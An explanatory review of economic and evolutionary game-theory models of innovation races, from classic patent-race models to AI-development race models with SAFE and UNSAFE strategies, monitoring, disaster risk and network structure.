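# Innovation races on networks: how links between competitors and collaborators shape who decides the outcome

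## Races, networks and three kinds of link

In an innovation race, firms, laboratories or states compete to be first to develop a technology. The winner takes all or most of a prize, such as a patent, a market or a military advantage. In most models of these races, every competitor faces every other on equal terms. Real relations between competitors are more varied. Two car makers may compete for customers but be partners in a battery laboratory, and a small company may watch one large competitor closely and ignore the rest. Researchers can represent these relations as a network, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, and study what difference they make.

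In an invented example, five firms, A to E, all want to be first to patent a battery that charges in one minute. Firm A has agreements to exchange test results with B, C and D, which have no agreements with one another. Firm E works alone, but it is the oldest company in the field, and managers at the other four tend to copy its habits, including how much safety testing it does before building the next prototype. Whose decision determines when the battery arrives and how safe it is? A could end its agreements, B could double its budget, and E could stop testing. Each decision would affect the race through a different mechanism, and a model that treats the five firms as interchangeable cannot represent these differences.

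### What economists mean by a patent race

The economic literature on patent races gives a basic account of how competitors behave when the first to succeed takes the prize. In Loury's model, from *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each of n identical firms pays a lump sum x for research at the outset. Spending more brings the discovery sooner on average. The chance that a firm has made the discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t), where h(x) is the firm's discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery now, given that it has not done so yet. The firms' rates add up, so if each of the five battery firms has a rate of 0.1 a year, the group has a rate of 0.5, the first discovery takes two years on average, and each firm has a one-in-five chance of making it. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out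 that, for patient firms, this gives the race the same strategic form as a Tullock contest, a kind of lottery in which more effort means more tickets.

Each firm's effort depends on when it pays its costs. If V is the value of the prize, a the sum of the rivals' rates and r the firm's discount rate, Loury's firm expects to earn Vh/(a + h + r) − x. As more firms join the race, each one invests less, although under a mild stability condition the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed instead that firms pay a fixed starting cost and then pay as they go until somebody succeeds. Expected earnings become (Vh − x)/(a + h + r), less the fixed cost, and each firm now spends more as rivals join. The effect reverses because a rival's success ends the firm's spending as well as its chance of the prize, so a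 high rate of spending is less of a burden in a crowded race. A detail of the cost structure can thus change the direction of rivalry's effect on effort, which is a reason for caution about any single model of a race.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms adjust their research over time and added a smaller reward for firms that imitate the winner. More rivals again raise each firm's effort under perfect patent protection, but may lower it when imitators are rewarded. She assumed that firms keep their findings to themselves, and studied in separate work the case where all findings are open. The battery firms fall between these two cases because A's results reach three of its four competitors.

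A firm cannot fall behind in any of these three models, because past research does not raise the present chance of discovery. A firm that has spent on research for ten years is in the same position as a newcomer. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed this out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* and built a model in which experience counts. In their model, the race is profitable for one firm but loss-making for two that both stay to the end. If both continue, the firm with the head start is the first to reach the point where it would break even against an active rival. It will stay from then on, so the follower can only lose money. The follower foresees this and leaves at the start, however small the gap, unless it has some chance of jumping ahead, for instance because the work has two stages and luck in the first can reverse the order.

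This discouraged laggard recurs in the work of Christopher Harris and John Vickers. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck. In its main model, which resembles a tug-of-war, a marker moves along a line between two ends, and each firm's effort raises the chance that the next step goes its way. The leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, explains that the follower cuts its losses because, to recover, it would have to win several expensive steps in a row against an opponent who would probably fight to win them back.

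People in a laboratory did not follow this prediction closely. In Zizzo's experiment *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), which shares its title with the theory paper, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind. Hammond cautions that the experiment departed from the theory by limiting players' budgets and charging for effort under a different rule.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that both risk a disaster that would end their profits if their research runs too far ahead of safety. Researchers who put races on networks have mostly used a simpler choice between SAFE (slower, costlier development with precautions) and UNSAFE (faster development without them).

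Earlier work also covers shared research. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, analysed a two-stage race between two firms, including what happens when the leader licenses its results to the follower or the two form a joint venture and pool their early findings. Two firms make only one pair, which either shares or does not. Five firms make ten pairs and therefore 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of sharing, so the pattern itself has to be described.

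### Networks and their shapes

In a network game, a player's payoff depends on its own action and on the actions of the players it has links to. A player's degree is the number of links it has. In the battery firms' network of research agreements, firm A has degree 3, firms B, C and D each have degree 1, and firm E has degree 0. The average degree is 1.2. A hub is a player whose degree is far above the average, and firm A is a very small-scale example.

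Clustering is the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other. A's three partners form three pairs, none of which has an agreement, so clustering around A is zero. If B and C signed an agreement, clustering would rise to one third. With high clustering, a player often hears the same thing from several neighbours, whereas A currently receives three separate streams of results and is the only firm that can combine them.

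Models of races use a few standard network shapes. In a well-mixed population, every player interacts with every other. Five players, for example, have ten links between them, and each has degree 4. Because all positions are equivalent, a modeller can ignore the network's structure. Most of the patent-race models above assume a well-mixed population.

A lattice is a regular grid, such as a chessboard with a player on each square who deals only with the players on squares that share a side with it. Away from the edges everyone has degree 4, as in the five-point drawing, but most pairs of players never meet. A habit that passes only between neighbours needs fourteen steps to cross from one corner of the board to the opposite one. Groups of similar players can therefore form and persist on a lattice, although no player away from the edges has more influence than another.

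In a scale-free network most players have few links and a few have very many. In a small example with ten players, player 1 is linked to players 2 through 7, player 2 is also linked to players 8 and 9, and player 3 is also linked to player 10. Seven of the ten have a single link, player 1 has six, and nobody is more than four steps from anybody else. Ten players are too few to show the exact pattern, a power law in which the number of players with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), for some constant γ. If γ is 3, each doubling of the number of links divides the number of players by eight. A network with 800 players with 2 links each would have about 100 with 4, a dozen with 8 and one or two with 16. The decline is slow enough that a large scale-free network contains players with hundreds of links, which almost never happens when links form at random.

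### What a line can stand for

Researchers studying innovation races have used the lines in network drawings to represent three relations that work quite differently.

A competition link joins two players competing for the same prize. When one speeds up, the other's chance of winning falls. All five battery firms are linked this way to one another, so their competition network is well-mixed even though their network of research agreements is not.

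A collaboration link joins players who share knowledge or resources, so one player's progress speeds the other's. Suppose each agreement adds 0.05 a year to the discovery rate of both partners. A's rate rises from 0.1 to 0.25, those of B, C and D rise to 0.15, and E's stays at 0.1. The total rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected wait for the battery falls from two years to fifteen months. But the partners are still rivals. B's rate is 50 per cent higher than before, but its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to just under 19, because its agreement also helped A, which gained from two other agreements as well. If B alone withdrew, its chance would fall further, to about 14 per cent.

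In an imitation link, one player copies another's behaviour. The link may run in only one direction, as when the four younger firms copy E, which need not notice them. It does not directly affect anyone's earnings. The links to E change nothing while E keeps its habits, but a change in those habits may spread even to firms that exchange no research with E.

For these reasons a theorem about one relation does not carry over to another. A hub in the competition network is a firm with unusually many rivals, which is no obvious advantage. Many collaboration links make a firm fast, while a firm with many incoming imitation links is copied by many others, whatever its own speed. An extra rival reduces a firm's chance of the prize, whereas an extra research partner raises its speed. Some models use a single network for competition and imitation, so players earn their payoffs from contests with their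 neighbours and then copy those same neighbours. This is convenient mathematically, but it would be wrong in the battery case, and a conclusion that depends on it may not hold where firms compete with one set of players and learn from another.

### Two ways to predict behaviour

After specifying the links, a modeller needs a rule for how players behave, and economists usually assume a Nash equilibrium. In Reinganum's definition for research races, each firm maximises its own payoff, taking its rivals' strategies as given, so no firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. This rule suits players who understand the game and can anticipate each other, as perhaps a few large firms with planning departments do. An equilibrium may be bad for the players, and a game may have more than one.

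In evolutionary dynamics, players do not look ahead. Each one follows some behaviour, receives a payoff, and occasionally compares that payoff with another player's. The better the other player is doing, the more likely the first is to copy its behaviour. A common form is the Fermi rule, under which player i copies player j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(πj − πi))), where πi and πj are their payoffs and β measures how strongly players respond to the difference. With β equal to 1, a player copies a player who earns one unit more about 73 per cent of the time and one who earns one unit less about 27 per cent of the time. The modeller runs the process many times, or solves it mathematically, and records which behaviour becomes common. The rule fits settings in which firms can see what successful competitors do but cannot calculate the consequences of their own choices.

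When a game has two stable outcomes, both approaches need a way to tell which is more likely, and the standard criterion is risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average than the other when the opponent is equally likely to play either. Suppose firms B and C must each decide whether to share results or withhold them. If both share, each earns 5; if both withhold, each earns 3; if only one shares, the sharer earns 0 and the other earns 4. Both sharing is an equilibrium because a firm that switched alone would drop from 5 to 4. Both withholding is also an equilibrium because a firm that switched alone would drop from 3 to 0. If the other firm is equally likely to share or withhold, sharing earns an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and withholding earns (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. Withholding is therefore risk-dominant, although both firms would earn more if both shared.

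### Who is pivotal

A player is pivotal if changing its action, or removing it, would change the outcome for the whole population. The term covers at least three situations, and in the battery race the pivotal firm is not the same in all of them.

E is pivotal because other firms copy it. Under the research agreements, it has only a one-in-eight chance of winning, and its departure from the race would lengthen the expected wait by about two months. But if E stops safety testing, four other firms may stop too.

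A is pivotal because removing it delays the discovery. If everyone's effort stays the same, each remaining firm's discovery rate falls back to 0.1 a year without A, and the expected wait doubles from fifteen months to thirty.

However, players may adjust their effort in response to one another, so a player can also be pivotal because its work leads others to work more. If A tests more cells, its partners receive more data, which makes each hour in their own laboratories more productive, and they may decide to put in more hours. Economists who study equilibrium on networks use the term "key player" for the player whose removal would lower total activity the most. A may be the key player, but this does not depend only on the number of links. A firm with two very productive partners can raise total effort more than a firm with three idle ones.

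## Races in which every player meets every other

Researchers first studied the AI race model in a well-mixed population and later placed it on networks. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when AI developers who copy their more successful competitors would end up working safely, and when a regulator would have reason to step in. Their results show the effect of a race's payoffs alone, without any effect from developers' positions in a network.

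### Payoffs in a two-player race

Two developers work through W rounds towards a final prize B, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI. In each round they also divide a benefit b, the revenue from intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. A SAFE player pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player avoids the cost and moves at speed s > 1, so it needs only W/s rounds.

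UNSAFE development carries two risks for a player. In each round, outsiders discover its conduct with probability p_fo, and it then earns nothing from that round. A disaster may also wipe out everything the player has earned in the race. The probability of disaster is p_r if the player is UNSAFE in every round, and proportionately lower if it is UNSAFE in only some rounds.

The table gives the payoffs from a single round. Its last column uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5, the values in the paper's main example of a short race.

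| Own action | Rival's action | Payoff from one round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 | 1.5 |

A SAFE player does well against an UNSAFE rival in this example because half the time the rival's products go unused and the SAFE player has the market to itself. The last row contains p_fo² because an UNSAFE player earns something only if it escapes detection, which has probability 1 − p_fo. It then earns b/2 if its rival also escapes and b if its rival does not. Its average earnings are (1 − p_fo)[(1 − p_fo)b/2 + p_fo·b], or (1 − p_fo²)b/2.

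Han and colleagues allowed three strategies for the race as a whole: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and conditional. A conditional player plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. The next table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left. The symbol π_SU is a SAFE player's payoff in one round against an UNSAFE player, and the other symbols follow the same pattern.

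| | Against always SAFE | Against always UNSAFE | Against conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | B/2W + π_SS | π_SU | B/2W + π_SS |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)π_US + (1 − s/W)π_UU] |
| Conditional | B/2W + π_SS | (s/W)π_SU + (1 − s/W)π_UU | B/2W + π_SS |

An UNSAFE player who beats a SAFE one collects the prize B after W/s rounds, an average of sB/W per round. Players of equal speed split the prize. A conditional player never beats an UNSAFE rival, because its single SAFE round leaves it behind until the end.

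A hundred such players copy one another by the Fermi rule, with β = 0.1, and rarely, one of them tries a random strategy. Han and colleagues calculated the share of time the population spends playing each strategy in the long run.

### When the prize outweighs the rounds

In the early regime, the technology is close and the prize is much larger than what players can earn along the way. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, against a round benefit of 4, so the round payoffs hardly matter. Two SAFE players get B/2W each, and two UNSAFE players get (1 − p_r)sB/2W each. When a SAFE player meets an UNSAFE player, the UNSAFE player gets (1 − p_r)sB/W and the SAFE player gets almost nothing.

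The players are collectively better off if all are SAFE when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/2W, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. Whether SAFE behaviour will actually spread is a separate matter, and here Han and colleagues relied on risk dominance. Against a rival equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE, a SAFE player earns more if

B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W).

The right-hand side equals (1 − p_r)·3sB/2W, so the condition is p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). The same condition applies to the conditional strategy, because a conditional player also loses the prize to an UNSAFE rival.

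For s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. If the probability of disaster is below 0.33, UNSAFE development spreads and gives the players the highest average payoff. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where SAFE behaviour is better for the players collectively and spreads without help. The dilemma zone is between the boundaries, where all would be better off SAFE but UNSAFE behaviour takes over. The calculations for the population of 100 match this division, with UNSAFE players dominating at p_r = 0.6 and SAFE and conditional players dominating at 0.9.

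The type of dilemma changes within the zone. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows from the payoffs. At p_r = 0.6, a player facing a SAFE rival earns 50 per round by being SAFE and 60 by being UNSAFE, while a player facing an UNSAFE rival earns almost nothing by being SAFE and 30 by being UNSAFE. UNSAFE pays more in both cases, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so even a reliable promise from the rival to be SAFE would not make SAFE the better choice. At p_r = 0.7, being UNSAFE against a SAFE rival earns only 45. A developer certain that its rival was SAFE would then choose SAFE too, and the remaining problem is trust. The change occurs at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Within the zone, credible assurances could therefore be enough above that value, but below it somebody has to change the payoffs.

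The lower boundary depends on the model's use of average payoffs per round, which makes a prize count for more if it arrives sooner. If players cared only about their total winnings, the prize would be worth B whenever it arrived, s would drop out of the comparison, and all-SAFE would be better for the players at any positive risk of disaster. The innovation zone exists because the model treats early arrival as a benefit in itself. That may be reasonable for a medical technology that saves lives every year, but it is a value judgment that the model assumes rather than derives.

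### When the rounds outweigh the prize

In the late regime, the finish is so distant that the prize adds almost nothing per round. If the race lasts a million rounds, the same prize adds a hundredth of a unit to each. The players' decisions therefore depend on the round payoffs, and the dilemma can reverse.

With the same example values and a probability of disaster of 0.2, a player facing a SAFE rival earns 1.0 by being SAFE and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 by being UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, it earns 1.8 by being SAFE and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 by being UNSAFE. SAFE is the better choice in both cases, so it spreads and everyone earns 1.0, although each would have earned 1.2 if all had been UNSAFE. SAFE behaviour is attractive partly because a player can take over the market when a rival gets caught. This benefits one player at the other's expense, while both bear the cost of precautions. In general,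 all-SAFE is collectively better only if p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), which is 0.33 here. This threshold now depends on detection instead of speed.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, for instance by monitoring less. They found that a moderate level of monitoring gave the highest average payoff even when the risk was high enough to make SAFE behaviour the right choice.

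There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The paper measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. The result also depends in part on the conditional players' payoffs. A conditional player facing an UNSAFE rival is UNSAFE in every round but one, yet the payoff table gives it no risk of disaster. If it faced that risk, its boundary in the late regime would coincide with the collective one, so it would spread only where SAFE behaviour was best for all. The reversed dilemma would then depend on the players who are always SAFE, who produce it with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 only if the chance of detection in a round is above roughly 0.18.

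Han and colleagues also let an UNSAFE player's disaster destroy some or all of a SAFE rival's earnings. This does not change the boundaries in the early regime, where the SAFE player would lose the prize anyway. In the late regime it favours UNSAFE behaviour, because a SAFE player is no longer protected from an UNSAFE rival's disaster.

### From two developers to N

The N-player version is in the paper's Supporting Information. If k of the N developers are SAFE, the total speed of the group is k + s(N − k), and each developer's share of the round benefit is its own speed divided by this total. For groups containing both kinds of player, the round payoffs are

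- SAFE: (1 − p_fo)·b/(k + s(N − k)) + p_fo·b/k − c
- UNSAFE: (1 − p_fo)·sb/(k + s(N − k))

If everyone is SAFE, each player earns b/N − c. For simplicity, an investigation exposes either all UNSAFE players or none, so with N = 2 the formula for two UNSAFE players gives (1 − p_fo)b/2, slightly less than in the original model. This difference does not affect the early regime.

The UNSAFE players finish first and divide the prize among themselves. A SAFE player wins a share only if all N are SAFE. The lower boundary of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/s, because the comparison between all-SAFE and all-UNSAFE divides the prize by N on both sides. To find the upper boundary, one adds up the payoffs of each strategy over every possible composition of the group, giving each composition the same weight. This is the appropriate weighting for a behaviour that starts with one player and spreads to all,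 since it passes through every mixture on the way. A SAFE player's total is a single term, B/NW. An UNSAFE player's total is (1 − p_r)(sB/W)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), because it may share the prize with anything from zero to N − 1 others. Writing H_N for the sum in the last bracket, SAFE is risk-dominant if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s·N·H_N).

With s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. The formula matches the one in the Supporting Information, which also gives 0.94 for five. The compliance zone shrinks towards nothing as the number of developers grows, although the main text describes it as disappearing. In a large group, a single UNSAFE player is enough to deprive all the SAFE players of the prize, and larger groups are more likely to include at least one UNSAFE player.

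In the late regime, additional developers widen the reversed dilemma because each pays the full cost of precautions but the market they share does not grow. With b = 4 and c = 1, five SAFE developers would each lose 0.2 per round, so Han and colleagues raised b to 6 for these calculations. With b = 6 and no detection, all-SAFE is collectively better above a disaster probability of 0.33 with two developers, but only above 0.83 with five. The conditional strategy is risk-dominant from 0.17 upwards in both cases. Using this result to argue for risk-taking or for fewer competitors assumes a fixed market, which may not hold for a technology that creates new demand.

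### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which developers choose how much safety to give up, rather than choosing between two actions as in Han and colleagues' model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability decides the race when µ is high,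 but when µ is low, a team can make up for low capability by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same situation and choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Its expected payoff from winning exceeds its expected payoff from losing to an equally careful rival by e times the safety level. But lowering safety also reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because its own safety level affects the outcome only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. This probability increases with enmity and with the number of teams.

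If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, and prefers to let the leader win if that level is too dangerous. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to Δ/e to make overtaking unattractive. It can be fully safe if it is far ahead, but takes large risks if the runner-up is close. Armstrong and colleagues also solved an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 2.

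| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Risk increases with enmity, information and the number of teams throughout this table, and later authors usually summarise the paper this way. But most of the effect of information comes from teams learning about themselves. Learning about rivals adds at most 0.09 to the probability of disaster in these examples, and it can also reduce that probability. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, the probability is 0.78 if capabilities are private and 0.67 if they are public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. At µ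 = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 0.047 to 0.040.

### Information about what a rival is doing

Fudenberg and Koh reach a very different view of secrecy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a constant rate g that is slower than full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. Until a disaster strikes, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a proportional rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

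The outcome depends on the hazard, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant, λ, everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. When λ is below this value, racing is worth the risk to both and permanent restraint is impossible. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When λ is above this second value, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that never does, and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range is from 0.5 to 1.

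Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new capability for a period L before deploying it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race unobserved for that period and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. Restraint fails below the intermediate range even if there is no delay, and survives above it however long the delay is. Within the range, restraint survives only if L is short enough. If the discount rate is 3 and the other values are as before, the longest delay that allows restraint is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

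Both papers are internally consistent. They disagree because their players learn different things and differ in whether they can still respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable everyone is before making a single, irrevocable choice. A leader who discovers a close pursuer can protect its lead only by taking more risk. It cannot offer to slow down if the pursuer does the same, since neither will move again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm repeatedly learns what the other is doing and adjusts. A firm keeps to the slower pace because, if it sped up, its rival would notice and start racing too. This information makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium however long the delay.

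It also matters whether the race has a finishing line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits indefinitely, so a breach can always be punished later. In the early regime of Han and colleagues' model, conditional players observe their rival after every round and respond at once, but a delay of one round is enough to lose them the prize, so they do no better than players who never respond. Openness about rivals' conduct should therefore help most when no single advance decides the race. Companies that expect a decisive breakthrough are closer to those in the 2013 model.

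Faster detection can backfire even in a race where firms respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at a fixed speed, and each can stop once, permanently. Stopping removes the danger of further research, while profits continue. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay, an equilibrium exists in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Prompt detection rules this out when each firm is sure that the other is rational. But if each suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops, a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because with quick detection it loses little by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and still better monitoring restores it. A regulator who introduces partial transparency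 might therefore make the race worse until monitoring improves further.

### A disaster that does not deter

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a sufficiently high risk of a shared disaster leads firms to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the size of a shared disaster has no deterrent effect. Two players each decide when to deploy a technology whose value V changes over time. The leader pays a cost I to deploy. If deployment succeeds, which happens with probability π, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it fails, both lose D. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D.

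A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves a threshold of V = I/((1 − 2S)π). If I is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, players deploy once the technology is worth 12.5, however large D is. With D = 200, the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 62.5. Between 12.5 and 62.5, a player deploys at an expected loss because it would face the same chance of losing D if the rival deployed instead. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential loss D grows.

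The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy now anyway, with the same chance of failure, so Tan's follower cannot lower the risk by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can lower it by pausing, because only the more advanced firm determines how far research has run ahead of safety. Which description is better depends on how close the nearest rival is, and may change during a race. In an informal discussion of verification, Tan recognises that a leader could take its time if it had proof that its rival was years away, but that proof a rival was about to finish could set off a last-minute sprint.

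Tan also claims that the cancellation holds for any number of players, because D appears in every payoff and so drops out when any two payoffs are compared. Tan makes this claim in a passage on the model's limitations and leaves the formal treatment to future work. It is plausible in the simplest case, where the winner takes everything and some rival is certain to deploy immediately. Comparing leading with following then gives a threshold of I/π for any number of rivals. If no rival is certain to deploy immediately, a player has to estimate when the others will move, and the probability of disaster may differ between leading and following.

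The cancellation also fails when players differ. If a developer believes that its own technology would succeed with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × D, so a bigger potential disaster gives it more reason to deploy sooner. With several rivals, the calculation would depend on which of them was likely to win.

### Rivals without identities

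Apart from such differences in skill or safety, the players in all these models are interchangeable. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which uses the N-player payoffs to test how language models play the race, notes that the round payoffs depend on how many rivals choose each action, not on which rivals they are, so k in the formulas above is a count. If developer 3 switches from UNSAFE to SAFE and developer 4 does the reverse, everyone else's earnings stay the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the two most capable teams determine the risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's the leading firm does, but any player in the same position would have the same effect.

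The copying process also treats all developers alike. In a population of 100 SAFE developers with B = 10,000, W = 100 and a disaster probability of 0.6, the payoffs and the Fermi rule imply that one developer who turns UNSAFE has a nearly two-in-three chance of eventually converting all the others. One developer can therefore decide the outcome, but each of the hundred has the same chance of doing so, because they all face the same rivals and are equally likely to be copied. Their chances can differ only if some developers meet or copy only certain competitors, as they do in simulations of the same race on networks.

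## The same race on a network

In Han and colleagues' race, every developer has the same rivals and the same developers to copy. Han and all three colleagues also worked on a sequel that removes this symmetry, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022). It places up to about a thousand players on networks of different shapes and lets them race against, and copy, only their neighbours. In much of the dilemma zone, populations with hubs ended up safer than well-mixed ones. This result depends heavily on how the model measures a player's success.

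### One race for every link

Each link stands for a complete two-player race. A player with four neighbours runs four races at once, each with its own finishing line and prize, and uses the same strategy in all of them. Its success is the sum of its payoffs from these races. Cimpeanu and colleagues included only players who are always SAFE or always UNSAFE. They expected conditional players to make little difference in the early regime, at least on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours.

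Their standard example of the early regime keeps the earlier study's values, including a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and s = 1.5. If the probability of disaster is 0.5, a player earns the following amounts per round from each link.

| Own strategy | Neighbour SAFE | Neighbour UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | 75.6 | 38.25 |

Two SAFE players each get half the prize, worth 50 per round, plus 1 from the round. An UNSAFE player that beats a SAFE one gets 150 from the prize and 1.2 from the round, but the risk of disaster halves the total. A player earns more by choosing UNSAFE, whichever choice its neighbour makes, although both would earn more if both chose SAFE than if both chose UNSAFE.

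Each player starts with a random strategy. The simulation then repeatedly picks a player and one of its neighbours, and uses the Fermi rule to calculate the chance that the first copies the second from each one's total payoff. It sets β to 1, up from 0.1 in the well-mixed study. Players change strategy only by copying a neighbour, so a strategy that dies out cannot return. Updating all players at once gave similar results.

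Cimpeanu and colleagues compared four main networks.

| Network | Players | Links per player | Clustering | Generations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (well-mixed) | 100 | 99 | Complete | 1,000 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 | None | 1,000 |
| Barabási–Albert | 1,000 | 4 on average | Low | 10,000 |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin | 1,000 | 4 on average | High | 10,000 |

Each generation has as many copying opportunities as there are players. The lattice wraps around at its edges, so every player has at least four neighbours.

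The last two networks are scale-free and grow one player at a time. In the Barabási–Albert model, a newcomer makes two links, and its chance of choosing a particular player is proportional to the number of links that player already has. Early arrivals therefore tend to become hubs. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, the newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the players at both ends. This also favours well-connected players, since a player with ten links can be chosen through any of them. But here every newcomer completes a triangle. Both procedures produce a power law with γ = 3, so the main difference between the two networks is their clustering. With 1,000 players, the power law implies that the largest hub typically has about 60 to 80 links.

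For each type of scale-free network, the team generated ten networks and ran 25 simulations on each. Each reported result is the fraction of players who are UNSAFE near the end of a run, averaged over all 250 runs.

### Lattices change little, hubs change more

On the complete graph, the simulations reproduced the boundaries from the earlier study. About half the players start SAFE, and the strategy that earns more in an evenly divided population takes over. That strategy is the risk-dominant one, so UNSAFE behaviour spreads up to a disaster probability of about 0.78.

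The lattice gave almost the same result. A few SAFE players survived just below the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, where there had been none before, and adding links to diagonal neighbours made a negligible difference. SAFE players on a lattice can form groups and earn 51 from one another, but a group shrinks if the players at its edge earn less than their UNSAFE neighbours. Where a straight line separates a SAFE group from an UNSAFE one, a SAFE player at the edge has three SAFE neighbours and one UNSAFE neighbour, and earns 3 × 51 + 1.8 = 154.8. The UNSAFE player opposite earns 3 × 38.25 + 75.6 = 190.35, so the SAFE player copies the UNSAFE player. With diagonal links, three of each player's eight links cross the line, and the SAFE player falls further behind.

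At higher risk, this calculation favours SAFE players. A straight edge would hold above a disaster probability of about 0.59, but the simulations showed no improvement at probabilities that low. One likely reason is that groups growing from a random start have ragged edges, where some UNSAFE players can exploit two or three SAFE neighbours.

Lattices do matter in other games. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models a population whose members choose whether to attack others and whether to defend themselves with AI tools. Defending without attacking prevailed over a substantially larger range of conditions on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. The lattice's weak effect in the race is therefore specific to the race's payoffs and not a general rule.
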